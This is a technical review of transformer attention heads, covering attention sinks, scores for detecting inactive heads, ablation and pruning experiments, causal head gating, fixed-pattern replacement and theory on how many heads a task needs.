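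To study how a head comes to attend to tokens but read almost nothing from them, researchers trained a transformer with one layer and one head on an artificial task. Each sequence begins with a special start token. The characters "t", "e" and space act as triggers, and the character after a trigger is a copy of the one before it. All other characters are drawn according to how often one character follows another in Shakespeare. The feed-forward network learned these character statistics, and the head learned the copying. At triggers, the head attended to the preceding character. Everywhere else it attended to the start token, whose value vector became very small. Setting the attention layer's output to zero ruined the copying but left the other predictions intact.

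Guo and colleagues explain the sink by two effects that reinforce each other during training. Once the feed-forward network predicts ordinary characters well, anything the head adds there makes the prediction worse, so training moves the head's attention weight to the token whose value vector does the least harm. As that token gains weight, what remains of its value vector does more harm, so training shrinks the vector further, which favours moving even more weight to the token. Both trends continued after the model had nearly learned the task. When Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that lets all weights be zero, the model learned the task without a sink.

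Saved checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B followed a similar course. In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and full stops rose early in training and then stayed above 90%, while the value vectors of these tokens shrank. But this analysis used a single short text, so it provides some evidence that the process can occur in a large model but little evidence of how widespread it is.

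### Twelve scores for inactive heads

A threshold on the first token's share of the weight would flag the Llama-2 head on Wikipedia but miss a head that uses a different sink or attends broadly to tokens with short value vectors. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore compared several ways of detecting inactive heads and tested each by switching off the heads it flagged. Their six basic scores cover the weights, the values and the head outputs. In the table, T is the number of tokens, H_i the entropy at position i, v_j a value vector and o_i the head output before the projection.

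| Score | Formula | Flags a head if the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i A_{i1}$ | high |
| Average entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i H_i$ | low |
| Value norm of the first token | $\lVert v_1 \rVert$ | low |
| Average value norm | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert v_j \rVert$ | low |
| Output norm at the last token | $\lVert o_T \rVert$ | low |
| Average output norm | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \lVert o_i \rVert$ | low |

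The other six divide each score by its average over the heads in the layer. For the average output norm n of head h, in a layer with M heads, this gives

$$r_h = \frac{n_h}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{g=1}^{M} n_g}$$

A head with r = 0.1 has outputs a tenth as long as the layer's average. Dividing by that average helps because typical norms vary a lot with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value norm of 1.0 could be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

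The scores flag partly different heads. With thresholds that flagged about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, even the two most similar scores overlapped on only 58% of the heads that either one flagged.

The main experiment used 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. For each MMLU question, the researchers computed the scores afresh and zeroed the outputs of the flagged heads. They varied the thresholds to flag up to 30% of heads and recorded the largest share they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's. Averaged by family, the results were as follows:

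| Family | Models | Heads zeroed using the first-token score (%) | Heads zeroed using the best other score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 1.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| All | 14 | 4.6 | 12.2 |

On average, more than 12% of a model's heads were unnecessary for a given question. A head's average output norm relative to its layer was the best score for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. The first-token score did particularly badly on OLMo-2, perhaps because OLMo-2-7B splits its attention weight between two sinks, as its attention maps show. The score also did poorly on Qwen2.5-7B, which tends to use the second token as its sink.

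The first-token score identifies 7.6 percentage points fewer heads than the 12.2% that the researchers could zero, a shortfall of about three fifths. The paper describes this gap between the scores as a failure to identify more than 7% of inactive heads, but that figure is a share of all heads.

The comparison also favours the alternatives, because it uses whichever of eleven scores worked best on MMLU for each model. A fairer test uses the same score for every model. The paper reports such a test for three models, in which an average of 2.6% of heads could be zeroed using the first-token score and 8.6% using the relative output norm. Measuring outputs after the projection gave 8.3%. The advantage of output norms therefore doesn't depend on choosing the best score for each model or on how a head's output is defined.

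Two other benchmarks showed the same pattern. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, the best alternative scores allowed 21.4% of heads to be zeroed, compared with 10.0% for the first-token score. On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the figures were 14.5% and 6.9%. Figures for individual models are less reliable. On PIQA, the first-token score allowed none of Llama-3.1-8B's heads to be zeroed, but 31% of those in its fine-tuned version. Small fluctuations around the 1% limit may cause such jumps, since fine-tuning hardly changed the distributions of scores.

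These heads may not all be inactive. In the fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, flagging 15% of heads on MMLU took a threshold of 0.457, so a flagged head could have output vectors almost half as long as the layer's average. Such a head still contributes something, though less than its neighbours. Accuracy survives without it, but this shows only that the head can be removed on that question.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss the effect of removing a head, because the model reads the question once and the researchers compare the probabilities of a few answers at the last position. The score can stay the same if the head matters elsewhere in the text or shifts all the answers equally. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test longer answers, where a single mistake can ruin the rest of the answer.

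### Pruning heads that attend to the start token

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* provides evidence about longer answers, though it removes the same heads for every input. It scores each head by its average attention weight on the start token during MMLU questions, then prunes the highest-scoring heads by zeroing their blocks of the output projection, without further training. It leaves the first and last layers intact.

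Before pruning in bulk, the researchers ablated heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Ablating heads with high scores had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy, while ablating heads with low scores had more varied effects and occasionally reduced accuracy sharply. This pattern was clearest in deep layers, where high scores were most common. In the early layers of Gemma and Qwen, ablation did little harm even though the scores were low, and in Llama, ablating some early heads with high scores did affect accuracy.

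On multiple-choice questions, pruning these heads cost little. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy over eight tests fell from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B. The losses were much larger when the same ratio of pruning was followed by tasks that require the model to write an answer, such as school maths problems (GSM8K) and short programs (HumanEval):

| Model | Maths, full (%) | Maths, pruned (%) | Programs, full (%) | Programs, pruned (%) |
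|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.2 | 26.3 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.5 | 66.7 | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 44.5 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.1 | 31.7 | 75.0 | 54.3 |

After pruning, Qwen3-4B lost less than a point on multiple-choice questions but nearly two thirds of its accuracy in maths. At least some of the pruned heads must therefore be necessary for working through a problem. This is consistent with their being dormant on the MMLU questions used to choose them and active on other text.

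The start-token score was still a better guide than the alternatives on these two tasks. Qwen3-4B scored 18.8% in maths after pruning with Wanda-SP, which uses the sizes of both the weights and their inputs. Wanda-SP sometimes did better on other measures. With 25% pruning, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.7 to 20.6 with the start-token score but only to 10.8 with Wanda-SP. Yet the start-token score preserved more multiple-choice accuracy, 63.1% against 57.2%. These results support using the score to rank heads at low pruning ratios, but not treating a high score as proof that a head is useless.

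### Whether doing nothing is useful

Ablation can't show whether a model needs a dormant head to stay inactive. Zeroing the head will barely change the model either way, because the head was already doing almost nothing. A more informative test is to remove the head's attention sink so that it can't stay inactive.

In the four-token example, removing the first token would leave the other three with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their contributions would be 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0, and the sum would rise from 0.59 to 5.0. A head that had added almost nothing could then add a large vector unrelated to the current token. *Garbage Attention* cites evidence that models trained with a start token do substantially worse without it. The start token can therefore be essential even if many of the heads that attend to it are dispensable.

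Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each layer lets positions take in information from one another, and if every head did this at every position, the vectors could become too alike for later layers to distinguish the tokens. On this view, a sink lets a head skip mixing where it isn't needed, which helps the model preserve the information already at each position.

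Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that one kind of task requires an attention sink. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero at every other position. The task imitates real heads, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. The theorem is that a single softmax layer can make its error arbitrarily small only if its weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position without a trigger.

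If a position without a trigger gave substantial weight to an ordinary token, the value matrix would have to map that token to something close to zero. This is because the output there must be zero, and the tokens' contents vary independently, so their values won't reliably cancel. But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it must output the average of the ordinary tokens, and it can't do that if their values are close to zero. The weight must therefore go to the start token, whose content is never included in the average.

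The result is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees a sink at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also proves that a head whose weights need not sum to 1 can solve the task with no attention on the start token, and small trained models behaved as both results predict. The proof establishes that softmax heads sometimes need sinks, but not how many of the sinks in a large language model serve this purpose.

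Some sinks carry information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish heads that use a sink to add nothing from heads that use it to broadcast, adding the same substantial vector at many positions. If the first token in the example had a value norm of 5, like the others, it would supply 90% of the summed contributions instead of 15%, with no change to the attention map.

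The value norm separates the two cases. Suppose a head gives a sink s at least 1 − ε of its weight, its output has a norm of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If a head puts 90% of its weight on the sink, its output norm is at most 0.1 and every value vector has a norm of at most 5, then the sink's value norm can be at most 0.67, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel anything larger. If the head instead broadcasts the sink's value, all positions receive nearly the same vector, scaled by their weight on the sink, so the head's outputs lie along roughly a single direction.

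Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a family of image models that treat patches of a picture as tokens. In the largest model, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value norms below a fifth of the usual size. Many deeper sinks had ordinary value norms and outputs along one direction. Setting the values of the apparently empty sinks to zero made little difference to the model's final patch vectors, but replacing them with ordinary values, or blocking attention to these sinks, disrupted the patch vectors. This is good evidence that the inactivity itself matters. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution was also disruptive, as expected if the model uses what the sink writes.

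These experiments cover image models in which every token can attend to every other. In language models, the short value vectors that Gu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues measured suggest that many first-token sinks are empty, but an average over heads could hide some that broadcast.

Researchers have also tested what sinks are for by giving heads another way to produce almost no output, such as a gate that can scale a head's output towards zero. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats the success of such designs in reducing sinks as strong causal support for the view that sinks let heads do nothing. In the image models, however, gating eliminated the sinks that Fesser and colleagues had classed as empty, but the number of broadcasting sinks went up. Fesser and colleagues reduced the broadcasting sinks by adding a separate route for information that all positions share.

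Models also differ in how they produce sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces them to a combination of components, including learned constants in the queries and the way GPT-2 encodes position. Other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these components. An explanation of how one model creates sinks may therefore not apply to another, even if sinks serve a similar purpose across language models.

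## Removing or replacing heads and layers

To find out whether a model would do worse without a particular head, researchers have to remove or replace the head and run the model again. The attention map shows only which tokens the head attends to, and the head's output shows only what it adds to the residual stream.

The simplest change is zero ablation, which multiplies the output of each head by a mask variable ξ that is normally 1 and sets it to 0 for the head under test:

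$$\mathrm{MHA}(x) = \sum_{h} \xi_h\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)$$

Here Att_h(x) is the contribution of head h after the output projection. If the score falls, the model depended on that contribution. No statistic of the attention weights can establish this dependence.

Zeroing a head's output can make the head look more informative than it is. Suppose a head writes a vector close to (5, 0) at every position of every text. This output carries almost no information, but later layers have adapted to the 5 during training, so removing it may disrupt them. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the output with its average over many texts. But Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that an average can itself be out of place on an unusual input.

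An unchanged score is even harder to interpret, since a removable head need not be an inactive one.

### One head at a time

Michel and colleagues applied zero ablation to two trained models. The first translated English into French and had 6 layers of 16 heads for each of three kinds of attention: within the source sentence, within the translation so far, and from the translation to the source (called encoder-decoder attention or cross-attention). The second was the smaller BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

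"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" reports the effect of removing each of a translation model's 96 encoder heads, one at a time. Only 8 removals changed the BLEU score significantly (p < 0.01), and 4 of those raised it. The full model scored 36.05, the largest loss was 0.53 and the largest gain was 0.24. With 96 tests at this level, about one significant result would be expected by chance even if no head mattered.

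The effect of removing a head also carried over to some extent to text from another domain. For both models, the correlation between the effects on the two test sets was above 0.5.

Michel and colleagues next reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. This did not make BERT significantly worse for any layer, and the largest drop was 0.96 percentage points. It also did little harm in most layers of the translation model, but reducing the last encoder-decoder layer to one head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU. These figures slightly understate the harm, because the best head was chosen on the same data used to measure performance. When they chose it on other data, reducing that layer lowered the score by 18.89 BLEU, and the drop was significant for half of the model's 18 attention layers.

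### Removing many heads together

A model with 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets of heads, so nobody can test them all. Michel and colleagues instead ranked heads by how strongly the loss responds to each mask variable:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

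The second form multiplies the head's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. A head scores low if its output is small or if the loss hardly depends on the direction of that output. One forward and one backward pass per text give the scores of all heads, which Michel and colleagues then normalise within each layer.

The absolute value stops opposite effects from cancelling. If the derivative is 0.3 on one text and −0.3 on another, the plain average is 0, but the score is 0.3. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so a head that always does harm can rank as high as one that always helps. The derivative measures the effect of a small change in the mask near 1, while pruning sets the mask to 0.

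Michel and colleagues then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest scores and without retraining. Ranking heads by these scores worked better than ranking them by single-head ablations. They could remove up to 20% of the translation model's heads and up to 40% of BERT's with no noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. On three other tasks, they could remove more of BERT's heads, about 50% for grammatical acceptability and paraphrase and 60% for film review sentiment.

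Encoder-decoder attention was again the most sensitive to losing heads. Removing more than 60% of its heads ruined the translations, whereas the model still scored around 30 BLEU when either encoder or decoder self-attention kept only 20% of its heads.

Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning throughout the training of a smaller German-to-English model to see when dispensable heads appear. After one or two passes over the data, the loss in performance grew in proportion to the number of heads removed, so no group of heads was much less important than the rest. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85–90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

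Later papers sometimes overstate these results. Kadem and Zheng write that Michel and colleagues showed that 70–90% of BERT's heads can be removed with minimal loss, and their conclusion repeats the range as a general finding. The largest share removed without harm in the 2019 paper was 60%, on the sentiment task. Larger shares have been removed under other conditions. Reducing one BERT layer to one head removes 92% of that layer's heads, and Voita and colleagues removed 79% of a translation model's encoder heads, but they kept training the encoder as they pruned.

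*Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) says that earlier work often found one head per layer to be sufficient. Michel and colleagues found this for most layers when they reduced one layer at a time. But they concluded that neither of their two models could be reduced to one head in every layer without retraining or a substantial loss of performance.

### Dropping whole attention layers

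*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes much larger pieces from newer models. Dropping half of the attention layers in LLaMA-3-70B reduced performance by only 1.8% and made the model run 43.4% faster. Dropping feed-forward layers instead made performance collapse, because the model became much worse at distinguishing tokens.

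Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so when a layer is dropped, the next layer still receives everything except that layer's addition. If the addition is small, the next layer's input is almost the same as before. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) measured the cosine similarity between the features of successive layers in two Llama-2 models. Deeper layers changed the features less than earlier ones did, except for the last layer, which changed them most.

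A small change can still be important. Suppose the stream at some position is (100, 0) and an attention layer adds (0, 5). The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.999, so the layer appears to do almost nothing. But if a later layer reads only the second entry, all of its input from this position comes from the attention layer. The benchmark results of He and colleagues are therefore better evidence than similarity alone, although an overall drop of 1.8% could still include a large loss on one kind of task.

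He and colleagues attribute the redundancy to three things that limit attention's effect on the stream: sparse attention patterns, token vectors that are too similar, and attention outputs of small magnitude. They also find the redundancy in models with random parameters. These models have learned no functions, so their redundancy can't come from several layers learning the same one, and at least part of it must come from the architecture.

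### Causal head gating

Ranking heads once, with every head in place, doesn't show what happens as heads are removed. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* criticises early methods for evaluating heads in isolation and not accounting for overlap between them. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead fit gates for all heads together. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that scales a head's output before the projection. The model's parameters stay frozen, so the heads can't learn new functions while the gates change.

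A gate that ends up near 1 is ambiguous. The head may help with the task, or it may make no difference, so that training had no reason to close the gate. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, adding a slight pressure to the prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G)\; -\; \lambda \sum_{h} \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The function σ⁻¹ (a clipped inverse sigmoid) rises with the gate. A positive λ therefore pushes gates towards 1 and gives the values G⁺, while a negative λ pushes them towards 0 and gives G⁻. Comparing the two separates three roles:

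| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the task needs the head | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering: the head makes the task harder | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant: the head makes little difference | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A head with a G⁺ of 0.95 and a G⁻ of 0.10 has an irrelevance score of 0.86. One passage in the paper swaps the two gates in the last formula, which would give this head a score of 0.005, so the formula in the table must be the intended one.

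Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, with ten random seeds for each model and task. The shares of heads with a score of at least 0.5 were as follows:

| Task | Irrelevant (%) | Facilitating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0 | 25.6 |
| Common sense | 64.6 | 27.4 |
| Maths | 39.0 | 52.6 |

As a check, they switched individual heads on and off within the fitted gates. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, removing interfering heads made it more likely, and removing irrelevant heads changed little. The figures for syntax and maths imply that at least about a quarter of heads are irrelevant to syntax but not to maths. Pruning a model using only the syntax task could therefore remove many heads it needs for maths.

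Head roles also changed between seeds for the same model and task. In the instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, 72.8% of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one seed, but only 0.7% were in all ten. Roles were more stable for maths, where 38.3% of heads in the smallest model were facilitating in all ten seeds.

These two counts are extreme summaries of ten runs. A head with an 80% chance of counting as facilitating in any one run would do so in all ten only 11% of the time, and a head with a 10% chance would do so at least once 65% of the time. Still, if every head had a fixed role and the method measured it reliably, the two counts would be about equal. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, so a head's role depends on which others are active. Noise in fitting the gates may also explain some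 of the variation.

*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) has since used the three roles in work on correcting overconfident errors. If the roles vary as much there as they do for syntax, one run of the method would not be enough to label a head.

### Putting a fixed pattern in place of the learned weights

Removing a head takes away both its attention weights and its values. To test the weights separately, researchers can keep the values and replace the learned attention weights with fixed ones that don't depend on the text.

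You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models in this way from the start. Each fixed head always centres its attention on the previous, current or next token. The central token gets a weight of 0.40, its immediate neighbours get 0.24 each, and the tokens two positions away get 0.054 each. They compared models in which all attention was learned, only self-attention was fixed, or all attention was fixed. A fourth version had a single learned head, which was an encoder-decoder head in the last layer, and no encoder-decoder attention in the other layers.

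| Translation | All learned (BLEU) | Fixed self-attention | All fixed | One learned head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, small dataset | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| English–Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| English–French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Learned self-attention weights made little difference to these scores, while learned encoder-decoder weights made a large difference. This agrees with what Michel and colleagues found by pruning, a very different method.

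The fixed heads still improved translation. An English–Romanian model with no self-attention scored 27.0 BLEU, about 6 points below the model with fixed self-attention. The model evidently benefits from information about nearby tokens, but it doesn't need to learn how much weight to give each one.

BLEU also misses some losses. On a test of whether the model prefers a correct German sentence to a slightly altered one, fixing the self-attention reduced accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 87.5% to 85.8%, and the gap grew with the distance between subject and verb. When the alteration was a missing "nicht" ("not"), accuracy fell from 94.0% to 91.4%.

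Because You and colleagues trained the models with the fixed patterns in place, other parts of the models could learn to partly compensate. In models with four encoder and four decoder layers, removing the feed-forward layers lowered BLEU by 1.8 for the ordinary model and by 3.2 for the one with fixed self-attention. The results therefore show that a model can learn to translate without learned self-attention weights, but not that these weights have no effect in an ordinary trained model.

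Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, replaces weights in models that are already trained. He looks for heads whose average attention map depends only on the distance between tokens. If R is the average map (made symmetric by averaging it with its transpose) and π shifts every position by some number of steps, then πR and Rπ are equal when R has this property. The test measures how far they differ over all shifts in the set G:

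$$\delta(R) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\pi \in G} \frac{\lVert \pi R - R\pi \rVert}{\lVert \pi \rVert\,\lVert R \rVert}$$

Thornton divides the result by the value for a random matrix. He calls a head positional if the ratio is below 0.5 and a content head if it is above 0.9. In four models of the GPT-2 family, 1.0% to 6.9% of heads were positional. He replaced each positional head with the nearest fixed pattern that depends only on distance. As controls, he replaced the same number of content heads, either with even weights or with their own average attention map. He reported perplexity after replacement divided by perplexity before, so 1 means no change.

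| Model | Heads replaced | Positional heads, distance pattern | Content heads, even weights | Content heads, own average map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 5 of 72 | 1.017 | 1.444 | 1.015 |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 of 144 | 1.025 | 1.889 | 0.998 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4 of 384 | 1.000 | 1.015 | 1.001 |
| GPT-2 Large | 11 of 720 | 0.997 | 1.054 | 1.001 |

The last column matters most for interpreting attention weights. A fixed map worked about as well for content heads as for positional heads, as long as it was the head's own average. Positional heads differ in that a much simpler pattern is enough for them, one that takes T numbers instead of T² for a text of T tokens. Thornton replaced only a few heads at a time and measured perplexity on six texts, so these results don't show that a model could use average maps everywhere.

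The same approach worked in a newer model, Gemma-2-2B. Replacing its ten positional heads with distance patterns left perplexity almost unchanged (a ratio of 0.998), while doing the same to ten content heads raised it by 12.8%.

Thornton also tested whether replaceable heads are the ones a model can do without, by ablating each head of GPT-2 Small and comparing the 20 most dispensable heads with the 20 most positional. The two lists did not overlap. Thornton gives the overlap expected by chance as 20.8%, but the right figure for two lists of 20 out of 144 is 13.9%, or about three heads, and random lists would share none about 4% of the time. The correlation across all 144 heads is stronger evidence. The more positional a head was, the more its removal tended to hurt the model (a rank correlation of −0.40 between Thornton's measure and the damage). A head with a simple, fixed attention pattern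 may therefore still do work the model needs.

### How the protocol changes the removable share

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed far more heads than most earlier studies without retraining the model. Like Nam and colleagues, they froze the model and learned a gate for each head, but their gates were either open or closed. Training penalised open gates and any increase in the loss on a chosen benchmark. Removing 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads improved its perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 10.08 to 9.16. The table compares this result with others. Every study that removed many heads removed the same ones for all inputs, except the one that chose heads separately for each question.

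| Study | Removal | Further training | Task | Loss accepted | Share of heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | One at a time | None | Translation | No significant loss | 96 of encoder heads |
| Michel and colleagues | Many | None | Translation | None noticeable | 20 |
| Michel and colleagues | Many | None | Sentence inference | None noticeable | 40 |
| Michel and colleagues | Many | None | Sentiment | None noticeable | 60 |
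| Voita and colleagues | Many | Encoder | Translation | 0.15 BLEU | 79 of encoder heads |
| Bian and colleagues | Many | Whole model | Four of eight language tasks | Under 5% | 85 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Many, chosen for each question | None | Multiple-choice exam | 1% | 12 |
| Nam and colleagues | Gates fitted together | Gates only | Syntax | Irrelevance of 0.5 or more | 63 |
| Nam and colleagues | Gates fitted together | Gates only | Maths | Irrelevance of 0.5 or more | 39 |
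| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Many | Gates only | WikiText | None (perplexity improved) | 61 |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Many | Gates only | Last word of a passage | None (accuracy improved) | 47 |

Studies differ in both models and protocols, so comparisons between them are only suggestive, and comparisons within a study are safest. For the same BERT architecture and ranking method, the removable share rises from 40% to 60% when the task changes. For GPT-2-XL, it falls from 61% to 47% when the benchmark changes, and the learned gates select different heads.

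Choosing heads separately for each question removed the smallest share of heads in the table, even though a head didn't have to be dispensable on every input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for heads that were inactive according to a simple score, whereas training gates searches directly for a combination of heads that keeps the loss low. A gate can close on an active head if the loss stays low without it.

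Which heads are removed matters as much as how many. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 729 heads at random, perplexity rose to an average of 146.82 over five selections. The claim that 61% of heads can be removed therefore applies to a particular set of heads, selected for one benchmark.

### How the rest of the model compensates

Other heads may do the same job as the one removed. Suppose a model answers correctly when the right answer's score is above 1, and that score comes from two heads that each add 2. Removing either head leaves the answer correct, but removing both makes the model fail. Ablating one head at a time would therefore make both look useless. Kadem and Zheng observe that a common framework for testing explanations assumes that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present, and that this assumption often fails in neural networks.

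The figures published by Michel and colleagues can be used to test the assumption that heads have independent effects. When each of the 96 encoder heads is removed on its own, the changes in BLEU add up to a gain of about 2.6. If the effects were independent, removing every encoder head would improve the translation model. But BLEU fell from 36 to about 30 when only a fifth of these heads were left. The damage therefore comes from removing heads together, and ablating them one at a time would not reveal it.

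Compensation can also change the attention maps of the remaining heads. In GPT-2-XL, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured an average attention entropy of 1.27 nats per head before pruning and 3.53 among the surviving heads afterwards, on text that the model had memorised. Pruning could have raised the average simply by removing low-entropy heads, since heads that put nearly all their weight on a sink have low entropy and are often dispensable. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro reject this explanation because the pruning objective doesn't use entropy, but that doesn't rule it out.

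The totals show that the surviving heads' attention did become broader, though perhaps by much less than the raw averages suggest. The entropies of all 1,200 heads summed to 1,528 nats before pruning, and those of the 471 survivors summed to 1,664 nats afterwards. Because entropy is never negative, the survivors must have averaged at most 3.24 nats before pruning, compared with 3.53 afterwards. An attention map recorded in the full model may therefore no longer describe the same head once other heads are removed.

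Kadem and Zheng also mention backup heads, which become active only when ablation removes another head. A backup head makes the first head look redundant even though only the first performs the function in normal operation. Further training also helps the model adapt to the removal, so being able to remove a large share of heads with retraining is only weak evidence about what those heads were doing.

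### Removable heads can have a function

Removing the 729 heads improved GPT-2-XL's score on WikiText, but Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that it also removed most of the model's ability to reproduce memorised text. They collected passages from the training data that the full model could continue word for word when given the beginning. With prompts and continuations of 32 tokens each, the full model reproduced 5,540 passages and the pruned model 473, a fall of 91.5%.

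This doesn't mean that the heads stored the passages. Reproducing 32 tokens exactly is a demanding test, because one wrong token is enough to fail. If the pruned model got each token right 93% of the time, it would complete only about 10% of the passages. Random pruning also cut the count, to 330, but only by ruining the model's predictions in general. (The paper reports the same counts after random removal of 729 heads and of 558, which looks like a mistake in one of its tables.)

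The model's confidence is better evidence that the effect is specific. Before pruning, the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens averaged 7.68 on memorised text and 2.02 on other text. After pruning, the gaps were 3.86 and 1.76. The removed heads therefore contributed much more to predictions on memorised text, although the researchers did not match the two sets of text for predictability.

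The improvement on WikiText should also be interpreted cautiously. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro learned the gates on one part of WikiText, measured perplexity on another, and kept the configuration with the best score during training. Selecting 471 heads in this way adapts the model to Wikipedia articles, even though none of its parameters change. For each pruned model, they report results only for memorisation and the benchmark that guided the pruning, so losses on other tasks could be large.

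Thornton found a similar split on a smaller scale. Deleting the 20 heads of GPT-2 Small that ranked as most dispensable improved perplexity by 5%, while deleting 20 random heads multiplied it by 3.5. But on three classification tasks, the same 20 deletions lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. Replacing positional heads with fixed patterns changed accuracy on these tasks by at most 0.6 points.

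### Predicting how many heads are surplus

All of these experiments find surplus heads after training. Recent theoretical work tries to predict how many heads a task needs, so far only in simplified models.

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse a single attention layer that must pick out one relevant token from a sequence of random ones. That token carries a signal that varies from sequence to sequence. If the signal can take a fixed number of values, the best possible design needs one head for each value. With four possible values, for example, the error stays the same when heads are added beyond the fourth. If the signal varies continuously, each additional head still helps, but less than the one before.

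The best design normalises attention across all heads together, so that heads with low scores contribute almost nothing. Ordinary softmax heads can't switch off because each head's weights must sum to 1. Suppose a layer averages two heads over five tokens. One head puts all its weight on the relevant token, and the other, whose signal is absent, gives each token 0.2. Averaging them lowers the relevant token's weight from 1 to 0.6 and raises each of the others from 0 to 0.1.

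In a real transformer, the head could put its weight on a sink token with a short value vector. Sagitova and colleagues use a model with no such token, no output projection and no residual stream. They note that surplus heads do no harm in the limit on a different simplified task, learning a linear relation from examples. Whether a surplus head is harmful therefore depends on the task and the layer's design.

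Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many relations between tokens a layer can store. If every item in a vocabulary of m items may have links to others, and there are m′ links in total, then the keys of all heads together must have at least on the order of

$$D_K \sim \frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

entries, where d_model is the width of the residual stream. Twice as many links require roughly twice as many entries. It also matters how a layer divides these entries among its heads. When there are many more items than dimensions, their vectors overlap and the links interfere with one another. Several small heads, each handling fewer links, suffer less from this than one large head. In Adler's experiments with a simplified layer, the best number of heads grew in proportion to m/d_model.

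On this account, a model might need many heads even if each token has to attend to only one other token. Adler suggests that trained models with many prunable heads have more capacity than they need for the relations they use heavily, and that some important relations may occur in several heads because repetition reduces noise. This explanation fits the pruning results but doesn't yet predict them. Calculating the surplus capacity of a real model would require counting the relations its heads encode, and Adler argues that this number can't be observed directly because heads have several functions and store relations in overlapping directions.

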